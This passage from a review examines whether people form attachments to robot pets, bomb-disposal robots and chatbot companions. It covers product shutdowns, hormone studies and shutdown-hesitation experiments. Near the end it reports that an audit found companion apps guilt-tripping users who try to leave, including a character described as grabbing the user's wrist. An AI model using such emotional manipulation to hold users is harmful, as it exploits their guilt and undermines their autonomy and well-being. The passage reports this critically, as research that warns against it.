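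It is less clear how much attachment these habits show. Clearing the floor also helps the robot clean better. Khan and Blagrove warn that people use relationship words so readily for a cleaning appliance that the words alone can't establish a bond. Yet they classify the owners in Sung and colleagues' interviews as having an affectional tie, although their own procedure requires distress at an actual separation and the study didn't separate owners from their vacuum cleaners. Under a strict reading of that procedure, the result should be "not tested".

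Leaving out social features therefore seems likely to weaken attachment but not prevent it. A Roomba offers no comfort, so its owner is unlikely to depend on it for emotional balance. Some owners will still name it, and Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* that some have mourned one that stopped working.

No one knows how much weaker owners' attachment would be if a robot lacked its social features. Measuring the difference would require giving households the same robot with and without those features for several months, then taking it away. The Queensland trial of PARO, the robot seal, compared a working robot with a disabled one but did not measure attachment.

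The strategy also suits some products better than others. A company loses little by making a cleaning robot with no personality, but personality is most of what customers pay for in a robot pet.

### Hormones and touch

Several research teams have looked for evidence of a bond in people's bodies and behaviour. Imamura and colleagues (2023) found that owners of companion robots had more oxytocin than non-owners, and that contact with a robot lowered cortisol in both groups.

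The oxytocin result can't show that living with a robot raised anyone's oxytocin, because the team compared two different groups of people. Those with higher levels may be more inclined to buy a companion robot. Measuring the same people before and after they bought one would help settle this.

The drops in cortisol may also have been less similar in the two groups than they appear. Khan and Blagrove note that the team did not run an equivalence test, which tests whether two groups responded about equally. Owners could therefore have had a small extra benefit that the study missed. The study also lacked a condition in which owners touched an unfamiliar robot of the same model.

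A high oxytocin level is not a simple sign of a bond, because a robot may soothe people even as their oxytocin falls. Geva and colleagues (2020) found that touching PARO reduced people's pain and also lowered the oxytocin in their saliva.

Klumpe and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design. They compared a dog with an AIBO over month-long phases, varied the order, and measured oxytocin in urine. They concluded that the dogs were better social companions. This is relevant to whether robots can substitute for pets, but comparing a robot with a dog can't show whether anyone prefers one AIBO to another.

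Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing attachment in the strict sense. Families had a robot at home for seven days. The researchers staged a separation and reunion between mother and child, recorded heart activity throughout, and measured how long the child touched the robot. Children touched it significantly more while their mothers were away, as expected if the robot served as a safe haven that a child seeks out under stress.

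Another possible explanation is that a child whose mother has left the room has less to do and may pick up whatever is nearby. The study compared families with and without a robot, but it did not offer any child a second, unfamiliar robot. A comparison with a favourite soft toy would also have been useful. In addition, a robot is still a novelty after seven days.

Khan and Blagrove classify the result as "non-specific regulation", meaning the robot affected the children's bodies but may not have been special to them. For a full test, they suggest observing the same child with and without the robot, and adding a matched but unfamiliar robot. A child who went past the unfamiliar robot to reach their own would be much better evidence of attachment than any hormone level measured so far.

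### Jibo, Moxie and Luka

Jibo was a tabletop robot about 30 centimetres tall, with a round screen for a face. It danced and played word games, and it relied on its maker's servers. In 2019, after the business had failed, Jibo gave its owners a farewell message announcing that the servers would close, and it performed a last dance.

The Taipei Times (2019) describes how Christal White, a customer service director in Texas, was sad about the "death" of the Jibo she had owned for more than two years. The robot had started to annoy her by interrupting her conference calls, and she and her husband had talked about moving it to an empty guest bedroom. How much she was enjoying the robot at the time would not have predicted her sadness. Having the robot deliver the news with a farewell dance may also have made it more upsetting, because the dance presented the end of a service as the death of a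 character.

Moxie was a robot for children of about five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. The company told families that Moxie would soon stop working, because its conversation ran on cloud servers, and gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from a computer at home. This mainly helped families with someone who could set it up. Zhao and McEwen mention that enthusiasts have made similar efforts to maintain software for Jibo and for Cozmo, a small toy robot.

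The 19 families Zhao and McEwen interviewed in 2025 had a gentler experience. All but one still had their reading robot, Luka, which is 24 centimetres tall, recognises picture books and reads them aloud. The families lived in the Toronto area and had bought the robot shortly before the original study in 2021. The children were seven to ten by the time of the interviews.

Most families used Luka only occasionally. Ten families still used it for stories or entertainment, sometimes for a younger sibling. Twelve described some affection or concern for it. When the battery ran flat in one home, a nine-year-old boy cried that the family had killed the robot. He was relieved when it restarted, and they have kept it charged since. Ten children suggested that the robot had feelings or got lonely, though usually with a sheepish laugh.

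Keeping a robot for four years is weak evidence of attachment. A small object on a shelf takes no effort to keep, and families also keep baby books. One parent said that throwing away their Luka robot would feel wrong because it would be like throwing away a gift, not because anyone thought it was alive. The families had also volunteered for a robot study and were describing the four years from memory.

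The one family that parted with its Luka gave it to a younger cousin when they moved to a smaller flat. The mother said her daughter had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. But Zhao and McEwen's account is inconsistent, because they identify this family as Family 15 and elsewhere say that Family 15 displayed the robot under a name plaque the child had made. If the family did give the robot away, their case suggests that the child matters as much as the design, since the other families had the same robot.

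The contrast with Jibo and Moxie still matters for design. Luka's basic functions ran on the robot itself. When its maker stopped issuing updates, one family said it felt "cut off", but it could still read and play music. The children could lose interest at their own pace, and parents could choose when to let it go. Jibo's and Moxie's makers had left families no such choice, because they had made the robots dependent on a company that might not last. (Whether a manufacturer has a duty to provide a fallback, or at least fair notice, is a separate question.)

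### Robots sold on a bond in 2026

Manufacturers now advertise the bond between owners and their robots. Groove X's representative told Kamino and colleagues that the company regards a Lovot's life as eternal and is "committed to make it last forever". Sharp's representative said more cautiously that the company could not guarantee repairs indefinitely because it does not make all the parts. Groove X can keep its promise only while it stays in business, and one Lovot owner in the study said her hopes for her own robot depended on that too.

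Casio's robot pet Moflin apparently becomes more expressive the more its owner strokes or hugs it, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). This design rewards owners for touching it. Since February 2026, Casio has also supplied Moflin to a Tokyo hospital to keep child patients company. The children presumably have to leave it behind when they go home, so the hospital could learn a good deal about brief separations by asking them how they felt about leaving it.

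Sharp plans to release a new version of Poketomo, a palm-sized talking robot meerkat, in December 2026. Yukai Engineering has sold Mirumi in Japan since April. The robot clips onto a bag and turns its head when someone touches it.

The most ambitious claims concern Familiar, a furry robot from a company co-founded by Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot. When Angle unveiled the prototype in May 2026, he spoke of machines that can "build and sustain human connection". According to Banino, the robot will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with. It may nuzzle someone who is stressed, or invite someone who has been sitting for a long time to go outside.

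These two behaviours resemble the safe haven and the secure base, except that the robot would approach the person rather than the reverse. But if a robot comforts someone many times, that person may well start going to it.

Angle's co-founder Ira Renfrew says that attachment is not the aim. Renfrew told Banino that the company has no business model that profits from the time people spend with a Familiar, and described success as being "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". An outside researcher could check this by recording how often buyers see friends and leave the house, before the robot arrives and again a year later. The company expects to start selling Familiars in 2027, so a researcher could take the first measurements before any customer has one.

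## Do soldiers grow attached to bomb-disposal robots, and does it change what they do?

Bomb-disposal robots are a harder test than robot pets of how easily people become attached to machines. People who buy a robot pet usually hope to bond with it, but nobody designs bomb-disposal robots to win affection, and soldiers use them so that an explosion will destroy a machine instead of a person.

Bomb-disposal robots are tools that an operator controls from a distance, watching through the robot's cameras and using its jointed arm to inspect a suspected bomb or take it apart. One American model, the PackBot, weighs 42 pounds, is about the size of a lawn mower and has small treads that flip over to climb stairs, according to Brookings' *Robots at War* (2009). After an explosion destroyed one PackBot, at a cost of $150,000, one man wrote that at least nobody has to write a letter to a robot's mother.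 The US military had 150 ground robots in Iraq at the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military robots and the laws of war*.

### What 23 operators remembered

The best-known research on how soldiers feel about these robots is a set of interviews Julie Carpenter conducted for her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013). She interviewed 23 current and former members of US bomb-disposal teams, most of whom she found through other participants, so they are not a random sample. Each answered a short questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, in person or over Skype. Carpenter did not watch anyone work with a robot, so her findings about behaviour in the field rely on what operators remembered and chose to tell her.

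All 23 of Carpenter's interviewees defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many also described treating theirs as something more. An Army sergeant she calls Brady named his robot Elly and spoke to it with endearments while he used it to pull explosives apart. Wade called his robot Fido, and a colleague named Edison wrote "Ed" on his robot's arm. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest man named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle.

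Jed, a Navy senior chief, recalled that a younger team had named its robots and an older one had not, which suggests that whether soldiers name a robot depends on their team's habits as well as on the machine.

Some operators identified with the robot instead of seeing it as a companion. One called it "an extension of my hands", and another said he could tell who was driving a robot from the way it worked. Carpenter cites an experiment suggesting that people extend their sense of self more readily into machines that look less human. If so, making a work robot more machine-like could weaken operators' attachment to it as a companion but strengthen their identification with it.

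Operators described mixed feelings about losing a robot. Jed was angry that his team was "one step closer to having to get out of the truck", a little melancholy, and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not a person. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, felt some loss, but nothing close to what he would feel if a friend were wounded. After a bomb blew up a robot that one of Ben's friends operated, a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?"

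The joking makes it hard to tell how much operators grieved. Carpenter told Business Insider that some operators said they had held a funeral for a robot (*Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*). PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* attributes a story about a robot's 21-gun salute to a single Reddit user. Other operators felt no fondness. Aaron, who served in the Army, said the most common feelings towards the robots were anger and frustration, because the robots kept losing radio contact and sometimes spun in circles.

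These accounts are not enough to classify the operators' ties to their robots by Khan and Blagrove's procedure, because operators handle a robot as part of their job and Carpenter's interviews did not include a choice between robots. Brady said he would not miss a specific robot, because his unit had spares. But he also said that each robot had its quirks, and that if a bomb destroyed the one he had used for four months, he would have to "learn a whole new robot". This is a preference for a particular robot, but he may have preferred it because he knew how to operate it, not because he was fond of it.

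A story in Joel Garreau's *Bots on the Ground*, a 2007 Washington Post article, is closer to evidence of selectivity. A bomb-disposal technician brought the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop in Baghdad and said he wanted Scooby-Doo back, not a new robot. The article reports only one man's request, as the repairman remembered it.

### Would an operator protect the robot?

An operator who cares about a robot might hesitate to risk it and endanger a person instead. Armstrong raised this possibility in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington news story about Carpenter's research.

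Neither Carpenter's interviews nor the laboratory experiments on hesitation have shown an operator sparing a robot at a person's expense. Carpenter's participants reported that the danger to a robot did not affect their decisions, though one of them, Brady, gave a less clear answer than the rest. When Carpenter asked whether he had ever been reluctant to send a robot that might blow up, he said "yes and no", then explained that human safety came first and that he was reluctant because he would have to get used to a new machine.

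The interviews are weak evidence that the harm never happens. Operators described their teams as family, so they may be reluctant to admit it if they had put a colleague at risk to protect a robot. They could also easily forget a hesitation of a few seconds. Some said they shut out emotion while working on a bomb, which might stop their feelings about the robot from influencing them or just stop them from noticing the influence. Carpenter wrote that she had less information about decisions than about feelings, and she recommended further research.

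Reluctance to lose a robot can also be sensible, because a team that loses its only robot may have to send a person to the next bomb. Wade cleaned Fido, kept its batteries charged and stored it safely because if something happened to it, "it was your turn". An observer who saw an operator hold a robot back couldn't tell whether he was fond of it or was saving it for a worse bomb.

Attachment may affect the decision to retrieve a robot more than the decision to send it out. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said robots sometimes got stuck or lost their connection, and somebody might then have to walk out and recover them. He described retrieval as a technical nuisance and did not connect it with affection, but an operator who was fond of a robot might go out too soon, or go after one he should have abandoned. A study that measured only reluctance to send the robot out would miss this danger.

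Carpenter compares the robots with military working dogs, which the US military also classifies as equipment. A spokesperson for Lackland Air Force Base said that a handler can walk away from a damaged tank but never from a dog. The interviews can't establish whether leaving a stranded robot is more like leaving a tank or a dog.

### The test that a colonel called inhumane

Garreau's article also contains a famous story about sympathy for a military robot. During a test in Arizona, a robot with several legs cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg in each explosion. It was dragging itself forward on its one remaining leg when the Army colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane.

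Garreau heard this from the robot's inventor, Mark Tilden. The account of the colonel's reaction rests on Tilden's word, but other sources make the test plausible. In *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* (1995), Tilden proposed cheap walking robots that would set off mines by stepping on them and keep working after losing several limbs. He considered them too slow for military use and suggested supplying them to farmers in poor countries. But Charles Arthur reported in The Independent that Tilden was negotiating a contract for his robots to sweep a US Army testing range.

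Even if Tilden's account is accurate, it is poor evidence of the feared harm. Nothing in it suggests that the colonel had worked with the robot or depended on it. His reaction sounds more like pity for an injured animal than attachment to a particular machine. Stopping the test also put nobody in danger.

### Hesitation in the laboratory

Experiments can measure hesitation directly, but so far they have done so only with low stakes. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a puzzle game for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The researchers told them beforehand that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When it was time to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on.

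All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had given good advice and been agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had done neither. When it had only one of the two qualities, the averages were 15.3 and 17.7 seconds. The threefold difference is a rough estimate, because only eight people met the robot with both qualities and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues also considered whether people hesitated because a cleverer robot seemed more expensive. They thought this less likely but called for further measurements.

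In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 people each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot protested and said it was scared.

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
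| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left the robot on | 13 | 1 |
| Average delay among those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues also varied the earlier conversation. The robot joked and talked about its likes with some participants and was businesslike with others. The friendly version did not significantly change how many people left the robot on. Among people who switched off a protesting robot, those who had met the businesslike version took longer, 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2. The plea seems to have mattered more than the friendliness, perhaps because it was more surprising from an impersonal robot.

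Friendliness did have a cost, however. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision.

Participants lost nothing by leaving the Nao robot switched on, and some gave reasons that had little to do with sympathy. One said only that she had been given the choice, and another was curious about what the robot would do next. A bomb-disposal operator has a colleague's life to consider, which could easily outweigh a few seconds of discomfort.

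Experiments in which people destroy a robot are closer to what a bomb-disposal team risks. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises two. In one, people felt guilt and shame after smashing a "smart" robot with a hammer. In the other, they felt guiltier about destroying a robot than about destroying an object that did not respond to them. Kate Darling and colleagues reported in 2015 that people with high empathic concern hesitated to strike a small, simple robot, and that the link was stronger when the robot came with a story. That resembles the effect one might fear from naming a military robot, but again, hesitating put nobody in danger.

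The people with the hammer felt guilty about the robot, but they had still destroyed it. Jed and Ben said they felt sad after losing a robot, but they did not say that sadness had made them hold one back. Sadness may be a reason to look after operators, but it does not show that their judgement is impaired.

Oberlender and Erel's own experiment suggests that people can see a robot's end as a death after little contact with it. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes beside a faceless industrial robot arm, then switched it off. When the motors all stopped at once, as they normally do, most students described the arm as having died. When it first folded up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep. The researchers had programmed the arm to nod and follow the sorting, so it was more sociable than a bomb-disposal robot. They also did not measure whether the students hesitated to switch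 it off.

### When attachment goes with better teamwork

Attachment might also help a team do its job. *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action Robots* (You and Robert, 2018) reports an experiment with 57 pairs of people. Each person drove a small LEGO robot by remote control, and each pair had to move five water bottles past obstacles as fast as possible. Some participants built their own robot's head. Some pairs chose a team name, wore matching jerseys, and dressed their robots in infant clothes with the university's name on them.

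Building the robots and having a team identity both increased attachment. More attached pairs also finished faster (standardised coefficient −0.34) and were keener to keep working together (0.47). The first coefficient means that a pair one standard deviation above average in attachment finished about 17 seconds faster than the average of 259 seconds.

Attachment may not have caused the better performance. Participants saw their time before they answered the attachment questions, so doing well may have made them fonder of the robots. Building a robot's head raised attachment but did not correlate with speed.

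The lack of a correlation doesn't refute You and Robert's theory. If building affected speed only by raising attachment, the expected correlation would be about −0.1 (0.31 × −0.34), which would be easy to miss with 57 pairs. Pairs with jerseys and a name finished faster, but that may be because they felt more like a team, regardless of how they felt about the robots.

The experiment is a reason not to assume that attachment makes operators worse at their jobs. But nothing threatened the robots, so it can't show whether operators would sacrifice one when necessary. In later research, You and Robert found that bonds with robots could split a team into subgroups that acted like competing teams, according to DBusiness' *U-M Study*.

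You and Robert themselves warn managers against bonds that are too strong. They suggest making robots look less like people or pets, but this would help little with bomb-disposal robots, which already look like machines. They also suggest rotating robots between teams. That might weaken attachment, but operators would lose the familiarity with a robot's quirks that Brady valued, and clumsier handling could be dangerous.

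### Testing for a changed decision

Bomb-disposal robots have no friendliness setting, so a maker can't prevent this attachment by turning it down. Jed said his affection grew as the robot did work that could have killed or injured him. People also name robot vacuum cleaners, but they don't rely on them for their lives. Having the robot say it is expendable would probably add little, since operators already know that. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable."

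Soldiers' attachment may change as the robots become more autonomous. Carpenter's 2011 interviews were about robots that operators steered closely. The U.S. Army has since tested semi-autonomous robots that can detect, mark and destroy buried explosives, according to its article *SREHDing explosive hazards*. Operators who steer less may see the robot less as an extension of their own hands and more as a separate teammate.

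Whatever form attachment takes, the harm to test for is that it changes operators' decisions. Researchers could let operators work with one robot for several months and then run exercises with simulated bombs. In each exercise, the operator would choose between sending that robot, an identical spare or a person in a protective suit. In some exercises, the robot would get stuck, and the operator would decide whether to walk out and fetch it. Operators would also need practice with the spare, so that unfamiliar controls did not explain their choices.

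If operators risked their own robot as readily as the spare, there would be no sign that attachment was affecting their decisions, even if they had named the robot and joked about its funeral. If they held it back and sent the spare, they would be favoring it, but with little harm to anyone. The dangerous result would be operators sending a person, or going themselves, to save their own robot when they would have let the spare blow up.

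## Does a physical body make attachment stronger than a screen does?

All the robots discussed so far have bodies, so studies of their owners can't show how much the body matters. People also grow attached to chatbot companions, which have no body and which they use for friendship, romance or emotional support. If a body adds little to attachment, evidence about chatbots applies to robots too, and the makers of both face much the same choice about whether to discourage it.

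People tend to like a robot more, and to do what it asks more often, when it is in the room than when they see it on a screen. Researchers don't yet know whether people also become more attached to it, because studies comparing robots with screens have mostly measured other things.

### Body, room and touch

Researchers call the difference between a robot and a chatbot "embodiment", but the word covers at least three differences: the robot has a body, it is in the same room as the person, and the person can touch it. A study that compares a robot on the sofa with an app on a phone varies all three at once, and often the voice as well.

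An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| One group meets | The other group meets | The difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| A robot within reach | The same robot in the room but out of reach | Touch |
| A robot in the room but out of reach | The same robot on live video | Sharing a room |
| A robot on video | An animated character on the same screen | Having a physical body |
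| An animated character | The same voice without a picture | A visible form |
| A voice | The same words as text | Voice |

Each comparison works only if the two versions have the same software, voice and memory of the user. Choosing the right comparison is also hard. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), participants met both Pepper, a humanoid robot, and an Amazon Echo Dot, which served as the disembodied voice agent. But an Echo Dot is still an object in the room that people can pick up, though it lacks a body that moves and looks like a social creature.

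*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* has a cleaner design. A hundred people solved puzzles, and some of them received personalised advice from a robot in the room, a video of the robot or its voice alone. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of how robots adapt to their users, people learned more with the robot in the room than with either alternative. This is good evidence that physical presence can matter, but nobody measured whether participants became attached to the robot.

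### The same robot in the room and on video

In the best-known experiment on sharing a room with a robot, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. Both groups readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it, but people were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was physically there. The difference remained when the experimenters added three-dimensional information to make the filmed robot's gestures clearer, so it was not simply due to people misreading its request on video.

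People may do what a robot asks because they trust it, or just because refusing is awkward when it is nearby, so compliance isn't a sign of attachment. The same people kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room. They may have been polite or wary, but an attached person would be expected to seek closeness.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments of this kind. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, in the room than on a screen. People responded in much the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen and an animated character. Li concluded that the robot's presence in the room, rather than its body alone, made the difference. Li compared the direction of the effects but did not average their sizes, so the survey can't show how large the advantage is.

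The advantage may not be general. A newer analysis, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), pooled experiments that compared a physical robot with a version on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how socially present it felt or how engaged people were.

The average correlation for engagement was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.04. A negative figure apparently means that people were less engaged by the robot on the screen. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a moderate advantage for the physical robot, so they do not show that screens are as good as robots. The individual results also varied much more than chance would explain. Esterwood and colleagues tested whether the variation came from the use of virtual reality in some studies, or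 from measuring engagement by observation in some and by questionnaire in others. Neither seemed to explain it, and they did not report a similar test for touch. The participants were around 30 on average, so the analysis also provides little evidence about older people, who are among the main users of companion robots.

Results with children are similarly mixed. One experiment in *Responsible Personalisation* found that children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for an on-screen version of it. In another, having a body had no significant effect on how attractive or involving children found the robot. The one difference was that they enjoyed the physical version more, but only when it gestured.

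People can also like a robot in the room and still be guarded with it. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), people answered questions about their health from a robot in the room, the same robot projected on a screen, or an on-screen character. They liked the robot in the room best but disclosed the least to it, so it would have come last if disclosure had been used to measure closeness.

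### When people can't touch the robot

Touch may explain some of these inconsistent results. *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2006) describes two experiments with 32 people each. In the first, a physical body made the robot feel more socially present, and people rated both the robot and the interaction more highly. In the second, the researchers restricted touch, and the body had no effect or a negative one.

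A body may raise expectations that the robot fails to meet. People who see something soft or animal-like may want to stroke it, and may be disappointed if they can't or if it doesn't respond. A character on a screen doesn't invite touch in the same way.

But the experiments by Lee and colleagues are weak evidence for this explanation. Touch varied only between the two experiments, so another difference between them could be responsible. The second experiment had only 32 people, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. Touch can't be the whole explanation, because people in the book-moving experiment responded differently to a robot in the room in ways that don't depend on touching it.

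Lee and colleagues also found that lonely people felt a stronger social presence and responded more positively than others. This is a first reaction and may fade, as acceptance did among the more isolated participants in Baisch and Kolling's study.

A physical object can also give attachment a specific focus. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an app that turns an object its owner already cherishes, such as a plush toy, into an AI companion. In a laboratory comparison, 25 people rated this companion higher on six measures, including emotional bond, than a personalised one that existed only on a screen. This is one of the few comparisons to measure anything close to attachment.

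The comparison is biased against the screen, though, because the owners already loved their toys before the experiment began. Jiang and colleagues had interviewed nine other people about such objects, and most said they were attached to their particular toy and their history with it. One would have accepted a substitute with the same shape and feel. A new robot has no such history, but it can acquire one, as it did for the AIBO owners who wanted to keep their robots' scratches.

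### The same language model with and without a robot

Since language models became widely available, researchers have been able to compare a robot and a chatbot that run the same conversational software. The longest of these comparisons, *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), lasted two weeks. Each day, 26 university students did exercises at home based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen students used Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover, and 12 used a chatbot. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

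Trained annotators judged how often students revealed opinions, judgements or emotions, and how often they engaged actively with the exercise.

| Average share of responses | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing opinions or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Engaging actively | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

The two trends differed significantly for both measures (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03). A robot's advantage could therefore grow with time, which a single laboratory session would not show. The result also seems to conflict with Powers and colleagues' finding that participants disclosed least to the robot in the room. People may be more open with a small crocheted robot at home than with a humanoid that interviews them about their health.

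However, the body may not have caused the difference. The robot group received a speaker and heard the model's words aloud, while the chatbot group apparently did not. Members of the research team also helped set up the robots in students' homes. The groups therefore differed in every row of the first table, and also in whether a researcher visited them.

The study also measured disclosure and engagement, not attachment. Students who told Blossom more about their feelings might still not have minded when the researchers took the robot back.

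Two other comparisons favour having no body:

- For *Botson* (2026), people used OpenAI's GPT-4o through a low-cost robot and through a voice-only version. They rated the voice more helpful, at 4.33 compared with 2.83, and had no preference about which to trust. They said the conversation with the voice flowed better, partly because it sounded more natural than the robot, so the robot's voice may have counted against it more than its body did.
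- In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), the body was a virtual human on a screen. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 with the voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human, and the voice also scored higher for effectiveness. Adding a face did not help, but this can't show what a physical robot would do.

Helpfulness also differs from attachment, and people can be fond of a robot that helps them less. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that any body is better than none, since a clumsy robot can make good software worse.

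### Grief for a companion with no body

The clearest evidence that attachment doesn't need a body comes from people who have lost a chatbot companion. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) summarises research he did with colleagues on Replika, a companion app whose maker removed its erotic roleplay feature. They compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users became sadder, and some wrote as if the companion they knew was gone. There was also a backlash when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it was less like grief.

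In surveys, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, ranked it below all their human relationships. Neither product has a body, so something else must explain the difference, such as what each product is designed for and who chooses to use it.

The researchers also asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, voice assistant or car, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. A car has a body that its owner touches every day, so a body isn't enough to produce strong attachment. But people's predictions about grief may be wrong, and the list did not include a social robot.

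Khan and Blagrove also cite a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of people who had lost an AI companion, and they describe grief over such a loss as comparable to bereavement. They classify the grief that De Freitas and his colleagues documented as evidence of an affectional tie, and they classify the evidence from the families with the reading robot the same way. But the chatbot evidence is stronger on distress at separation, because the chatbot users actually lost something.

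De Freitas goes further and argues that chatbot users show all four signs of attachment in the strict sense, although he calls the evidence for one of them, the secure base, tentative. The evidence he cites does not meet Khan and Blagrove's standard, because nobody offered users a matched alternative to the companion they had lost.

One experiment gives a reason to doubt that these ties are always selective. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge with their perceptions of their own companion. Similar ratings don't prove that people would accept a replacement, but they suggest that people can quickly come to see a new chatbot much as they see their companion. If a robot's particular body slowed this convergence,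 robots could produce more selective ties than chatbots even if the feelings were no stronger. Nobody has run the same experiment with a robot.

Making a chatbot more lifelike does not always change its effects. In a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI (2025), people used a chatbot through text or one of two voice modes. According to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), the mode had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. This result applies only to the last row of the first table, since a voice is still far from a body. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely.

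Companions without a body may affect users' lives away from the screen. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who confided more in a chatbot spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.15), which in turn predicted slightly lower well-being (indirect effect −0.02). However, people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already withdrawing from others.

### What contact might add

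Some of a partner's effects on a person's body need contact, and Khan and Blagrove predict that these are what a physical body adds. They include warmth and affective touch, the slow stroking or hand-holding that can dull pain. A partner can reply supportively to someone under stress, or fall into a shared rhythm of speech and movement with them, without contact.

If they are right, a chatbot, an animated character and a robot that nobody can touch should all have the same effects on a person's body. A robot that responds to being held should differ from them only in the effects of physical contact.

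The prediction would fail if a robot behind a glass screen slowed people's heart rates during a stressful task and the same robot on live video did not, because the two versions differ only in whether the robot is in the room with the person. It would also fail if a touchable robot produced an effect that doesn't need contact and the other versions did not produce it.

However, in the same passage, Khan and Blagrove suggest that a body amplifies effects that don't need contact, because the robot shares the person's space. The two claims are compatible if the prediction is about which effects occur, not how large they are. But researchers testing that prediction in a small study could easily mistake a weak effect of the robot on video for no effect. For a fair test, they would have to state in advance how small an effect counts as none.

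Existing experiments barely test this prediction. Lee and colleagues' findings fit it, and Li's survey may seem to contradict it, but both concern people's opinions and behaviour, not effects on their bodies. The physiological studies of robot owners measured bodily effects but did not compare a robot with a screen. Khan and Blagrove also think it is not yet practical to test effects on temperature and resting heart rate with most current robots.

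Even if the prediction is correct, a body might not make attachment stronger. Attachment in the strict sense depends on whether people seek out the robot for security, and someone may do that with a voice on a phone. Physical contact could add a bodily dependence that the owner does not notice until the robot breaks. Khan and Blagrove warn that usage logs and mood questionnaires would also miss this dependence.

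### Charging, carrying and repairing

People also become attached to things they look after. De Freitas argues that AI companions engage two psychological systems, one that leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed and one that leads them to give care when someone else seems to need it. A companion app can exploit the second by acting hurt when the user tries to leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps that found such manipulative tactics in all of them, and an experiment in which the tactics kept people engaged longer. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also feels guilty about abandoning someone.

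A robot has real needs that its designers don't have to make up. Its battery runs down, it gets stuck under the furniture, and somebody has to carry it or send it for repair. The nine-year-old who cried when his family let their reading robot's battery run flat was responding to a need of this kind, as were the families who tidied up for a Roomba. De Freitas lists pets, people and AI companions, but not objects, as things that prompt care, though the Roomba may be an exception.

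But once a robot is charged, it needs nothing more until the next day, whereas a chatbot can send its user pleading messages at the end of every conversation. Some people also dislike the work of caring for a robot, like the few with dementia who refused robot pets. So it isn't clear that a robot engages the caregiving system more than a chatbot does.

The design probably affects attachment more than the body does. A robot that drives itself to its charger needs little from its owner, while one that whimpers as its battery runs down appeals to the owner's emotions to get charged. The worst case would be a robot that used a companion app's tactics. One app in the audit described its character grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving, and a robot with an arm could actually do that.

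De Freitas predicts that responsibility and guilt partly explain why people replace human company with an AI companion, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it. Researchers could test this with robots by giving some owners a robot that charges itself and others an otherwise identical one that they have to charge. If he is right and the same applies to robots, owners who have to charge their robot should feel guiltier about leaving it and see less of other people.

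### How much is settled

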